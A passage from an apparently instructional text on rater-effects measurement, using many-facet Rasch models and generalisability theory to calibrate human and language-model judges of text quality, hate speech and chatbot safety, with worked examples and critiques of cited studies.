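For a worked example, take a scale from 0 to 2, an output with θ = 1, a dimension with δ = 0, and thresholds at −1 and 1. For a rater of average severity, the log-odds of a 1 over a 0 are 1 − 0 − 0 − (−1) = 2. The log-odds of a 2 over a 1 are 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. To turn these into probabilities, give the score 0 a weight of 1. The weight of 1 is then e², or 7.39, and the weight of 2 is 7.39 × e⁰, which is also 7.39. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probabilities. A rater who is one logit more severe lowers both log-odds by 1:

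| Severity | Weights for 0, 1 and 2 | Probabilities | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 1, 7.39, 7.39 | 0.06, 0.47, 0.47 | 1.40 |
| ρ = 1 | 1, 2.72, 1 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 1.00 |

Here, one logit of severity lowers the output's expected score by 0.40 points. For an excellent output with θ = 4, the same severity lowers the expected score only from 1.95 to 1.88, because even the severe rater will nearly always give it a 2.

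The analyst has only the scores, so a program searches for the values of θ, δ, ρ and τ that make those scores most probable. Missing ratings don't enter the calculation, so not every rater has to score every output, as long as the raters are connected. The program can then convert each θ back into a fair average, the score expected from a rater of average severity.

It can calculate fair averages for raters too, by assuming that they all scored work of average quality. Two raters on the German writing test show why this is useful:

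| | Average score given | Fair average | Severity in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 10 | 3.48 | 3.94 | −1.02 |
| Rater 14 | 3.45 | 3.15 | 1.83 |

Rater 10 scored weaker essays leniently and Rater 14 scored stronger essays severely, so the two looked equally strict from the scores they gave. The fair averages of the most severe and most lenient of the 18 raters differed by 1.23 points, on a scale with only four levels.

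The formula gives each output a single θ for all its dimensions, so it poorly describes the answer about cooked rice, which deserved 5 for fluency and 2 for factuality. To calibrate each dimension separately, an analyst can fit the model to one dimension at a time, leaving out δ, or add a term for each combination of rater and dimension.

### Checking how well a rater fits

The model also predicts how much a rater's scores should vary. In the example, the average rater's expected score for the output was 1.40, with a standard deviation of 0.61. A score of 0 would be 2.3 standard deviations too low. Analysts calculate this standardised difference, z, for every score and summarise it for each rater in two ways:

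outfit = average of z²

infit = sum of squared differences / sum of expected variances

Infit and outfit should both be about 1. Outfit is sensitive to a few very unexpected scores, whereas infit gives more weight to outputs whose scores are hard to predict. Suppose a rater scores 39 outputs like the one in the example, with exactly as much variation as the model expects, then accidentally gives a 0 to the excellent output with θ = 4. This error raises outfit to about 3.0 but infit only to 1.26.

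The Council of Europe chapter reports two common acceptable ranges, 0.5 to 1.5 and a stricter 0.7 to 1.3. A high value suggests erratic scoring. A low value means the scores are more predictable than they should be, possibly because of centrality, halo or raters consulting each other. Automatic judges can also produce low values because they vary so little.

A rater can fit the model well and still be severe, because consistent harshness is easy to predict. The most severe rater on the German test had an infit of 0.93. *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) reports the same pattern across a whole panel. By the usual rule, no more than about 5% of standardized residuals should be beyond ±2, and no more than 1% beyond ±3. For 8,154 writing scores, the figures were 5.1% and 0.1%, yet the 29 trained raters differed in severity by up to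 4.26 logits, about a third of the range among the examinees.

Jin and Eckes (2022) found infit unsuitable for detecting centrality. A rater who gives every output a 3 will look unusually predictable if most outputs deserve a 3, but erratic if most deserve a 1 or a 5, because the scores will then be far from the model's predictions.

### Letting each rater have different thresholds

A better way to detect centrality is to estimate separate thresholds for each rater, replacing τ_k with τ_jk for rater j. On the scale from 0 to 2, the middle score is the most likely one for any output whose quality lies between the two thresholds, at least when they are in the normal order. Moving the thresholds apart therefore makes the middle score more common. The table compares two raters of average severity:

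| Thresholds | Chance of a 1 when θ = 0 | Expected score when θ = −2 | Expected score when θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 58% | 0.29 | 1.71 |
| −3 and 3 | 91% | 0.74 | 1.26 |

The second rater shows centrality, since the expected scores for a good and a bad output are only about half a point apart, compared with 1.4 points for the first rater. Widely spaced thresholds (those with a large standard deviation) therefore indicate centrality, while closely spaced ones indicate extremity.

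Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe centrality inconsistently. They first associate avoiding the high and low categories with smaller spacing between thresholds, then say that a larger standard deviation indicates centrality. The second statement is correct, and they use it when they interpret their results.

Separate thresholds require much more data. The Council of Europe chapter cites a guideline of at least 30 observations for each rater and ten for each score on the scale. With separate thresholds, each rater needs ten observations of every score. If a rater gives a 1 only 2% of the time, collecting ten 1s takes about 500 ratings.

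### The adjusted ranking of OpenAI's summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied this version of the model to OpenAI's summary ratings. The 15 raters gave 6,312 ratings to summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, including models of various sizes, human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. Weighted kappa was 0.47 for overall quality and ranged from 0.31 to 0.50 for the three specific dimensions.

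Most raters had severity close to zero. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also had very widely spaced thresholds for many systems, a sign of centrality.

The full adjustment put two models trained with human feedback ahead of T5, which had the highest raw average. The larger of the two, with 6.7 billion parameters, had ranked third on raw averages, behind T5 and a model that OpenAI had trained on human-written news summaries. Fitting only a partial credit model, which converts scores to logits but has no rater terms, moved the larger human-feedback model up to second.

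The researchers attribute the change in ranking to severe and central raters. But the larger model had gained a place before any rater terms were added, so part of the change came from changing the scale or from rounding the average scores, as the partial credit model required.

The data were also sparse for such a detailed model. The researchers fitted it separately to each of the 19 sources, so each fit had an average of about 22 ratings per rater. Even if each rating covered all four dimensions, most raters gave the lower scores too rarely for stable threshold estimates.

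### Ranking systems from separate fits

Separate fits cause a more basic problem. Suppose systems X and Y are equally good, with θ = 1, and the severities of four raters on a common scale are −1, 0, 1 and 2. The first three raters score X, and the last three score Y. Each fit sets its own average severity to zero:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| True severities | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Severities in the separate fit | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
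| Estimated quality | 1 | 0 |

Y now appears a full logit worse, although the systems are identical. Its panel was harsher overall, and a separate fit can correct only for differences within a panel. If the program instead sets the average quality in each fit to zero, every system gets the same average, so the ranking is meaningless.

Separate fits can share a zero point if the same raters score every system and are equally strict with each. In the OpenAI data, most but not all raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, and their estimated severity varied from system to system. The unit of measurement could also differ between fits, because each had its own thresholds. *Optimal Linking Design for Response Model Parameters* (Barrett and van der Linden, 2017) points out that results from separate estimations need linking functions before they can be compared. Without such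 a link, the adjusted ranking isn't good evidence that the human-feedback models were better.

Fitting one model to all the summaries would be simpler. In the example, scores from the two raters who rated both systems would show that Y's panel was harsher. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried adding a term for each system but couldn't estimate it, probably because every summary already has its own θ. Adding a point to a system's term and subtracting one from the θ of each of its summaries leaves every prediction unchanged. An analyst can instead leave out the system term, estimate the quality of all summaries together, and average the results for each system. This requires enough overlap between raters, which the shared articles probably provide.

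### Alternatives to the Rasch model

Several other models describe the rater's judgment differently. Most of them need more ratings per output or more outputs per rater.

| Approach | Main assumption | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Many-facet Rasch model | Quality, difficulty and severity add up in logits | Connected raters, with about 30 observations each |
| Hierarchical rater model | Each output has a true score, which raters report with bias and error | Several raters for a good share of the outputs |
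| Signal-detection model | Raters perceive quality imperfectly and draw their own lines between scores | Many outputs per rater at every level of quality |
| Generalisability theory | Scores behave like ordinary numbers, and raters are a sample from a larger pool | Ideally a crossed design, with more than a handful of raters |

The standard Rasch model treats every additional rating of an output as new evidence about its quality. If 100 people rate the same chatbot answer, the estimate of θ becomes very precise. A hierarchical rater model places a true score for the output, such as 4, between θ and the ratings, which scatter around that score. More raters make the estimate of the true score more precise, but one answer is still limited evidence of how good the chatbot is.

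Each rater in a hierarchical model has a bias and a spread. A rater with a bias of −0.5 and a small spread would score about half of the outputs that deserve a 4 as 3s and the rest as 4s. If every output has only one rater, the analyst can't tell whether the lower scores come from this bias or from worse outputs.

A signal-detection model separates a rater's strictness from their ability to notice differences. Suppose two raters each fail to flag half of the unsafe answers. One may recognise the danger but consider it acceptable, while the other may not recognise it. Adjusting for strictness could largely correct the first rater's scores, but the second rater needs training.

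*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) describes a related model for yes/no labels. Each rater has a sensitivity, the chance of saying yes when the true answer is yes, and a specificity, the chance of saying no when it is no. A rater with 40% sensitivity and 60% specificity says yes 40% of the time whatever the true answer is, so their labels carry no information. The model also allows some items to be harder than others. Han and colleagues tested it on thousands of dental X-rays that the same five dentists had checked for early decay, and on pairs of sentences labelled by crowd workers.

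Such a model infers the true answers from the raters' own labels. The labels would fit equally well if every true yes were a no, every true no were a yes, and the raters were mostly wrong. Han and colleagues therefore require every rater to do better than chance. Rater accuracy is also hard to estimate for rare categories. If 2% of answers are unsafe, a rater who labels 500 answers will see only about ten unsafe ones. Even if the analyst knew which ones they were, an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

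Generalisability theory divides the variance in scores among outputs, raters and remaining disagreement, then predicts how reliable an average would be with more raters. It doesn't adjust individual scores. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the method with simulated ratings of 120 written requests. For three human raters, the variance was 0.871 for real differences between requests, 0.145 for rater severity and 0.391 for remaining disagreement. If the goal is only to rank the requests, severity cancels out when the same raters score all of them, so the reliability of a single rater is 0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391), or 0.69. If the level of the scores matters too, severity counts as error and reliability falls to 0.62. Averaging three raters raises these values to 0.87 and 0.83.

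The same method can show whether to run the same automatic judge again or use a different one. In Kishore's simulation, running one AI model five times with one prompt gave a reliability of 0.78, while running two models once on each of two prompts gave 0.88 with only four runs. But variance estimates from very few raters are very uncertain. With three AI models, the estimated variance in severity between models was 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

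Wind, Jones and Grajeda (2023), in *Does Sparseness Matter?*, compared generalisability theory with the Rasch model on simulated data in which most ratings were missing. Both gave useful information about rating quality, but the Rasch model made centrality and bias easier to detect. Kishore recommends using generalisability theory to plan how many ratings to collect and the Rasch model to check individual raters or adjust their scores.

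## Differences between dimensions: severity, halo and unused scale points

A rater's overall severity is an average over dimensions, so it can be zero for someone who is strict about facts and lenient about style. In an evaluation of an AI interviewing agent, the gap between two reviewers ranged from −0.13 to −1.40 standard deviations across dimensions, so a single correction would have been too large for some dimensions and too small for others.

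### A severity for each rater on each dimension

An analyst can handle this by adding a term to the many-facet Rasch model:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − γ − τ_k

Here γ (gamma) is the rater's extra severity on one dimension, so the rater's total severity on that dimension is ρ + γ. The values of γ sum to zero across each rater's dimensions and across the raters on each dimension. Otherwise the program could move a constant from ρ or δ into γ without changing any prediction.

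Take the earlier scale from 0 to 2, with thresholds at −1 and 1, and an output with θ = 1. An average rater's expected score is 1.40 on every dimension, if all four are equally difficult. Now suppose a rater has an overall severity of zero but is one logit too strict on factuality and one logit too lenient on fluency:

| Dimension | ρ + γ | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | +1 | 1.00 |
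| Relevance | 0 | 1.40 |
| Fluency | −1 | 1.71 |
| Safety | 0 | 1.40 |

The rater's average is 1.38, so the overall figures look normal. But if this rater scores system A and an average rater scores an equally good system B, A will seem less accurate and better written than B, and A's developers might spend a month on the wrong problem.

A single correction can even make the estimates on a dimension less accurate. If the same rater had an overall severity of 0.5, their full severity on fluency would be −0.5, which is still lenient. Their fluency estimates would already be 0.5 logits too high, and correcting only for overall severity would raise them by another 0.5, doubling the error.

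The program estimates γ from the gap between a rater's scores on a dimension and the scores that the other terms predict. A precise estimate takes a fair amount of data. In the example, the standard error of γ would be about 0.30 logits with 30 outputs and 0.16 with 100, even if the analyst knew the quality of every output. Some terms will also look significant by chance. With 15 raters and four dimensions, there are 60 terms, and about three would be significant at the 5% level even if every true γ were zero.

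Eckes studied a German writing test on which 29 raters gave separate scores for overall impression, treatment of the task and language. In 37.9% of the 87 combinations of rater and criterion, the rater was significantly harsher or more lenient than the model predicted, which is much more often than chance would produce. The same was true of only 3.6% of the combinations of rater and examinee. Sample size explains part of this difference, because each rater gave about 94 scores per criterion but only three per examinee, and a much smaller deviation could therefore reach significance for a criterion. The testing institute later replaced the three broad criteria with nine more detailed ones.

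### How to recognise halo

Halo can begin with a confident first sentence that makes the rater less inclined to check the rest of the output. It can also come from fatigue, when a rater decides that an answer is "a 4" and enters 4 for every dimension. Vague definitions have a similar effect, because a rater who can't tell coherence from fluency will give them the same score. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a review of 165 papers that used 204 names for dimensions of quality. The reviewers reduced these to 71 distinct criteria.

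Earlier studies that Clark and colleagues cite found that scores on different dimensions of text quality often correlate, and that evaluators may be conflating the dimensions. But scores can also correlate with perfect raters, because a weak model tends both to write clumsily and to get facts wrong.

Comparing raters helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose factuality and fluency scores correlate at 0.70 when the same rater gives both, but only at 0.40 when different raters give them. If the raters are equally consistent, real differences between outputs affect both correlations equally. The extra 0.30 therefore comes from how individual raters react to each output, and halo is the most likely cause.

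Analysts can also look at residuals, the differences between a rater's scores and the model's predictions. If a rater's factuality score tends to be too high on the same outputs as their fluency score, the residuals for the two dimensions will be positively correlated. But the model needs a separate quality for each dimension. With a single θ, the well-written but wrong rice answer would get similar predictions for fluency and factuality. Every accurate rater would have a positive residual for fluency and a negative one for factuality, and this negative correlation could hide halo.

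When only two people rate each output, a residual correlation is also hard to attribute to one of them. The estimated quality lies between their scores, so one rater's residuals mirror the other's and both raters show the same correlation. Having three or more raters per output can show which rater is responsible.

None of these comparisons can detect a halo that all raters share. If everyone trusts polished prose, the correlation between different raters' scores rises too. To test for a shared halo, the evaluator can roughen an answer's prose without changing any claim and give the two versions to different raters. If the rough version scores lower on factuality, the raters are letting style affect their judgment of the facts.

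Evidence from human ratings of text suggests halo but doesn't establish how strong it is. In the German writing test, seven of the 29 raters had an infit below 0.7, which can be a sign of centrality or halo. None of the 31 raters on the speaking test had an infit that low. Halo could explain this difference, because the writing raters gave three scores to the same essay while the speaking raters scored separate recordings for each task, but the tests also differed in other ways.

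Crowd workers don't always raise or lower their ratings on every dimension together. In the experiment by Karpinska and colleagues, GPT-2's average rating fell much more for relevance than for grammar when workers saw its stories beside human ones. These are group averages, so individual workers could still have been prone to halo.

### Checking that every score works

A five-point scale can have fewer than five useful points. The simplest check is to count how often raters gave each score on each dimension. A score that almost nobody uses adds little information, and the estimates of its thresholds will be unstable.

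The next check is whether the thresholds are in order. The table shows the chance of each score for an output with θ = 0, when the rater and the dimension are both average:

| Thresholds | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 1 and −1 | 42% | 16% | 42% |

With disordered thresholds, as in the second row, the middle score is never the most likely one, whatever the quality of the output. Raters mostly give a 0 or a 2 and only occasionally a 1. This doesn't mean they think a 1 is better than a 2. The analyst can check whether they do by calculating the average quality of the outputs that received each score, which should rise from one score to the next.

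The German writing test easily passed the threshold check, with neighbouring thresholds in order and at least 2.9 logits apart on all three criteria. Its raters still differed greatly in severity, so a scale can have clearly separated points even when raters disagree about how strictly to apply them.

Some programs make disordered thresholds impossible to see. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted a Rasch model to ratings of news summaries and confirmed that the raters had used all five scores. But they required the thresholds to be in order, so their results can't show whether all five scores worked as intended.

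If a score doesn't work, evaluators usually merge it with the neighbour closest in meaning and fit the model again. For example, the two lowest scores on the fluency scale from *Information Satisfaction* overlap, so they would be natural to merge. The evaluator should merge the same scores for all systems and in earlier ratings, or the averages will change for reasons unrelated to quality.

A scale point that raters rarely use isn't necessarily a bad one. If a safety scale separates harm that needs a doctor from permanent injury or death, raters may hardly ever use the last point because few outputs are that dangerous. Merging the two points might improve the model's fit, but it would erase the distinction that matters most.

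### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset in which several five-point scales failed for human raters. 11,143 crowd workers rated 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit on ten items. The items range from the comment's sentiment to whether it calls for genocide, and include a direct question about whether it is hate speech. That question had three possible answers, and the other nine items had five, often from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each worker rated 26 comments, including six from a small reference set that helped link all the raters.

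In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) combined the items into one hatefulness scale with a many-facet Rasch model. They merged answer options within several items because the fit statistics suggested that workers couldn't distinguish them consistently. In the published scheme, sentiment and respect keep five points, insult and attack/defend keep four, and humiliation keeps three. Status (whether the comment calls a group inferior), dehumanisation, violence, genocide and the hate speech question keep only two.

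The failures were mostly at the extreme end of the scale. A comment can be a little or very disrespectful, but it is hard to see what mildly agreeing that a comment calls for genocide would mean. Kennedy and colleagues also attribute the failures to the answer labels, since people interpret "agree" and "strongly agree" differently. Replacing these labels with descriptions of the comment's content might have preserved some of the scale points.

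Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.5 on the items before the mergers and rose on every item afterwards, with large gains for status, dehumanisation and violence. This is weaker support for the mergers than it appears, because merging answers removes all disagreement between them. Sachdeva and colleagues also chose the mergers to improve the model's fit to the same data. A new set of comments would be a better test.

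The corpus also illustrates correlations that don't require halo. All the items correlated positively, from 0.31 to 0.93. The highest correlation was between violence and genocide, as one would expect, since a call for genocide is a call for violence. Items far apart on the scale correlated much less, whereas a strong general impression would probably have raised all the correlations. Some halo is still possible, especially as the questionnaire lists violence immediately before genocide.

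### Nine language models on the human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave the same ten items to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. They estimated each model's severity while holding the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each item at the values from the human ratings. High scores in this corpus mean more hateful, so a severe rater tends to rate comments as less hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median human.

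They then added a term for each combination of model and item, the γ of the earlier example. Of the 90 terms, 30 were significant, compared with about nine expected by chance at the 10% level, the loosest threshold they mark. All nine models were more likely to label a comment hate speech than their overall severity predicted, but generally less likely to label it dehumanising, violent or genocidal.

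Two comments show the difference. In one, the writer swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of the human raters considered it dehumanising, compared with 22% of the models. The other described violence against disabled people. Around 88% of both groups considered it violent, but 75% of the humans considered it genocidal, compared with 11% of the models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the extreme items more literally and apply the "hate speech" label more broadly. Lowering all of a model's scores to match the average human severity would make its genocide ratings less like the human ones.

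The models also had trouble with the five-point scales. Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a separate Rasch model to the nine models' ratings of 5,990 comments, with all the original answers. The table compares the results with the human scale for the nine items that began with five points:

| Item | Difficulty for humans, in logits | Points kept for humans | Thresholds for language models | Agreement between language models (alpha) |
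|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −2.62 | 5 | In order | 0.86 |
| Respect | −2.26 | 5 | In order | 0.87 |
| Attack/defend | −1.10 | 4 | In order | 0.76 |
| Insult | −0.94 | 4 | One step out of order | 0.84 |
| Status | −0.51 | 2 | One step out of order | 0.73 |
| Dehumanisation | 0.61 | 2 | No clear order | 0.72 |
| Humiliation | 0.63 | 3 | In order | 0.82 |
| Violence | 2.22 | 2 | No clear order | 0.76 |
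| Genocide | 3.11 | 2 | No clear order | 0.55 |

The models agreed well on violence even though its thresholds were out of order. This can happen when raters use only the ends of a scale. If every model answers "strongly disagree" to most comments and "strongly agree" to the rest, the models can agree perfectly without using the three middle answers. Agreement was much lower on genocide, whose thresholds were also out of order. The comparison is slightly indirect because the agreement figures come from a reference set of 70 comments, not from the 5,990 used for the thresholds.

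Despite these differences, the comments fell in a very similar order on the models' scale and the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Someone who checked only the final ranking would have missed most of the problems with individual items.

Severity can also depend on what an output is about. When Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and targeted group, 82 of the 126 terms were significant. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the models' overall severity predicted.

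### Reducing halo

If an early answer influences later ones, changing the order of the dimensions should change the scores. Sachdeva and Boudol tested this with the language models by putting genocide first and sentiment eighth. Most models became more severe, but the change was significant for only four, the same four that ranked lowest on a general capability index. The largest significant effect was an odds ratio of 1.84 for GPT-OSS 120B. An effect of that size would lower the model's chance of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers from 50% to 35%.

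The reversal was incomplete because attack/defend and the hate speech question stayed at the end. The new prompt also left out an example from the dehumanisation item. These differences probably don't explain the whole effect, but they make it harder to attribute to order alone.

Sachdeva and Boudol also asked the models about one item at a time. Severity changed by no more than 0.18 logits for six models, while MiniMax M2.5 became 0.63 logits less severe. Neither test measured halo directly, because a model's average severity can stay the same while the correlations between its item scores change. Human raters may respond differently from models, since they get tired and remember their earlier answers.

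An evaluator could randomly assign some human raters to score all dimensions together and others to score one dimension per pass. If one-dimension passes reduce halo, the correlation between a rater's scores on two dimensions should fall towards the correlation found when the two scores come from different raters. The passes should be far enough apart that raters don't remember their earlier scores. Scoring four dimensions this way also means reading every output four times, so it may be worthwhile only for dimensions that are very important or especially prone to halo.

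Rotating the order in which raters score the dimensions takes almost no extra work. If half the raters score factuality first and the other half score fluency first, neither dimension always benefits from a fresh reading, and the evaluator can compare the groups. If, for example, polished but false answers average 2.4 for factuality when raters judge it first and 3.1 when they judge it after fluency, the raters' opinion of the prose is probably affecting their judgment of the facts. Rotation spreads this influence more evenly but doesn't remove it.

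Using different raters for each dimension prevents one person's fluency score from influencing their factuality score. But the factuality rater still reads the polished prose and may trust it for that reason. A stronger precaution is to give that rater a plain list of the answer's claims to check. Whoever prepares the list may leave out a claim, which then won't be checked, so a second person should compare some of the lists with the original answers.

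### Can the dimensions share one scale?

The Rasch model for hate speech can place ten items on one scale because the items are roughly ordered by severity. A comment that calls for genocide is nearly always disrespectful and insulting too, while a mildly disrespectful comment rarely calls for violence. We can therefore infer a lot about the likely answers from a single number.

Factuality, relevance, fluency and safety aren't successive levels of one quality. If a single θ covers all four, the rice answer and an accurate but badly written one could get the same score for opposite reasons.

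Cong and colleagues did use one θ per summary to cover coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Their data were 1,600 summaries from SummEval, a public dataset with scores from eight people. They fitted the human raters and 17 small language models separately, and the two sets of quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37. The two groups also had little similarity in which scores departed most from the predictions, with a rank correlation of only 0.09 across combinations of summary and dimension. Large departures were most common on coherence for people and on factual consistency for the language models.

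Adding a term for each rater and dimension left this second correlation weak. That isn't surprising, because such a term shifts all of a rater's fluency scores by the same amount, so it can't represent a summary that is fluent but false. To represent one, the model needs a separate quality term for each output on each dimension.

Good fit to a single scale is also weak evidence that one scale is enough. Eckes found no sign of separate dimensions in the German writing test, where infit for the three criteria was between 0.93 and 1.12. But if raters let their general impression decide all three scores (halo), the data will fit a single scale very well even if the dimensions are distinct.

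A multidimensional model gives each output several qualities:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_d − ρ_d − τ_dk

Here θ_d is the output's quality on dimension d, ρ_d is the rater's severity on that dimension, and τ_dk is the threshold for score k. The model also estimates how quality on the different dimensions correlates across outputs, so when an output has few ratings on one dimension, its scores on the others can improve the estimate of its quality on that dimension.

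This is useful when ratings are scarce, but it can bring halo back into the estimates. Suppose factuality and fluency correlate at 0.6, and an answer with no factuality ratings is 1.5 standard deviations above average in fluency. The model will estimate its factuality at 0.9 standard deviations above average, which would be badly wrong for the rice answer. If the true correlation is 0.3 and halo has doubled it, the estimate should be only 0.45. Direct factuality ratings reduce the problem because the model then relies less on the correlation.

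Halo also makes estimates look too precise. The standard model treats a rater's scores for the same output as independent evidence. If the errors in four such scores correlate at 0.5, their average is only as precise as an average of 1.6 independent scores. Kennedy and colleagues recommend the rater bundle model, which allows for this dependence, to estimate reliability more accurately.

Fitting each dimension separately avoids borrowing information between dimensions. It requires enough ratings and enough overlap between raters on every dimension, but a fluent style can then raise an output's factuality estimate only by influencing the factuality ratings. If a decision requires one overall number, the evaluator can choose the weights openly or set a minimum safety score that good prose can't offset.

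## Rater error and legitimate disagreement in safety ratings

Adjusting a severe rater's scores treats the severity as a mistake, which can be wrong for safety ratings. A strict rater may recognise a danger that the others overlook, or may accept less risk on other people's behalf. Subtracting the severity then removes information about the output.

The panel's average also depends on whom the evaluator hired. If nine of ten raters have never encountered a particular coded insult, the average mostly reflects their ignorance, and calibration moves the tenth rater's scores towards that average. Training can have the same effect earlier, because raters who keep failing the qualification test because they flag content the experts didn't will either stop flagging it or lose the job.

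The case for a shared standard is also strong. Without one, a 3 for safety has no common meaning, and a developer could improve a system's score by hiring more tolerant raters. A company has to apply the same policy to everyone, and outsiders can read and criticise a written policy more easily than ten raters' private standards. Leaving scores unadjusted doesn't protect minority views either, because the majority still outweighs them in an ordinary average.

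### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

The two arguments suit different purposes, which Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, recommend choosing between before any rating starts. Prescriptive guidelines tell raters to apply one standard, whatever they personally think. Descriptive guidelines ask for their own opinion, as a survey would. A content moderation team needs the first kind, and a researcher studying how people's views of hate speech differ needs the second. What counts as an error depends on the choice:

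| What the rater did | Prescriptive guidelines | Descriptive guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a threat in the text | Error | Error |
| Called a post hateful because it felt hateful, although the rules exclude it | Error | Valid answer |
| Called a post acceptable because the rules allow it, although it felt hateful | Correct | Error |
| Used personal judgment where the rules were silent | Gap in the rules | Valid answer |

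Adjusting for rater severity suits prescriptive ratings, but in descriptive ratings a rater's strictness may be what the researcher wants to measure. Differences in how raters use the numbers are still unwanted, since two people who both expect an answer to cause a mild stomach ache might score it 2 and 4. Anchors that describe events can reduce these differences without telling raters how much harm to tolerate.

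Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 crowd workers into three groups of 20 to test the effect of guidelines. All the workers labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, is a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
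| Apply a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition produced no more agreement than asking workers for their opinions. A safety rubric with a sentence or two per dimension may therefore leave raters using their own standards, while the evaluator treats their scores as if they all used the same one. The researchers chose only posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one, so the detailed criteria would probably make less difference on ordinary posts. The kappa of 0.78 shows that workers could follow the criteria, but not whether the criteria set the right boundary.

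### How ratings vary with raters' backgrounds

For one part of DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, 123 people in the US each rated the same 350 conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with the usual three to five. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

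Some of this disagreement may come from the scoring rule. Each rater answered 16 safety questions, and a single "yes" marked the conversation unsafe. If one rater wrongly answers "yes" 1% of the time and another 3% of the time, independently for each question, they would mark 15% and 39% of harmless conversations unsafe. A small difference in error rates could therefore be mistaken for a large difference in values.

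*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% rated the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The history of lynching is an obvious explanation for the gap, but the researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, and with groups this small, chance alone could produce a few gaps of that size among 350 conversations.

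The main analysis covered 252 raters and 1,340 conversations, with a separate term for each rater and each conversation. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to choose something other than "safe". Excluding the rater and conversation terms, the model explained 28.1% of the variation without such combinations and 29.7% with them, so a rater's group is a poor guide to that person's scores.

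Quality checks can remove the disagreement that researchers want to study. Homan and colleagues inspected raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, kept giving the same answer, or worked at a suspicious speed. In the 350-conversation part of DICES, they excluded six of 29 Black raters, five of 30 White, five of 26 Asian, three of 16 multiracial and none of 22 Latine raters. Most groups lost a similar share, but these counts don't show whether the checks removed the strictest raters within each group.

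Ratings of hate speech also depend on whom a comment targets. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (2022), Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues studied 4,276 Black and white annotators from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus who had rated comments about both groups. They fitted one Rasch model to comments targeting Black people and another to comments targeting white people, then compared each annotator's severity in the two. The median Black annotator's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white. For the median white annotator, the ratio was 0.97.

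The two figures come from separate fits, which may not share a zero point for severity, so their ratio, about 1.46, is more informative than either figure alone. An effect of that size would raise a 50% chance of choosing the more hateful answer to 59%. Annotators within each group varied widely, and for most individuals the difference was not significant.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) reports that, in several cases, pools of African American or LGBTQ raters scored comments differently from control pools. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) reports that patterns of answers to hate speech questions also varied with raters' age and personality.

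Relevant experience may have to come to mind before it affects a rating. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender from 1 to 5 for harm. Before rating, 60 of them talked to an AI interviewer about their own experience and received a written summary of it. Their ratings averaged 3.12, compared with 2.78 for the others. The two groups rated different mixes of topics, but the interviewed group also rated 25 of the 30 posts higher on average. By itself, recruiting people with relevant experience made no significant difference to the harm ratings.

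Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.111 without the interview to 0.066 with it, whereas rater training usually aims to raise agreement. The interview may have led people to think the researchers wanted them to notice more harm. Munir and colleagues consider the lower agreement evidence against this explanation, but agreement would also fall if that impression influenced some people more than others.

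### What a severity estimate cannot show

Because a rater model has no natural zero, its severity estimates can't show which raters are right. If four raters give every answer a 4 for safety and a fifth gives every answer a 3, the fifth may be a point too severe, or the other four may be a point too lenient.

More ratings from the same people wouldn't help, because the interpretation has to come from outside the model. For example, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) made no assumption about the true labels. It kept the Rasch formula but interpreted the parameter that normally measures a person's ability as a tendency to call things hateful.

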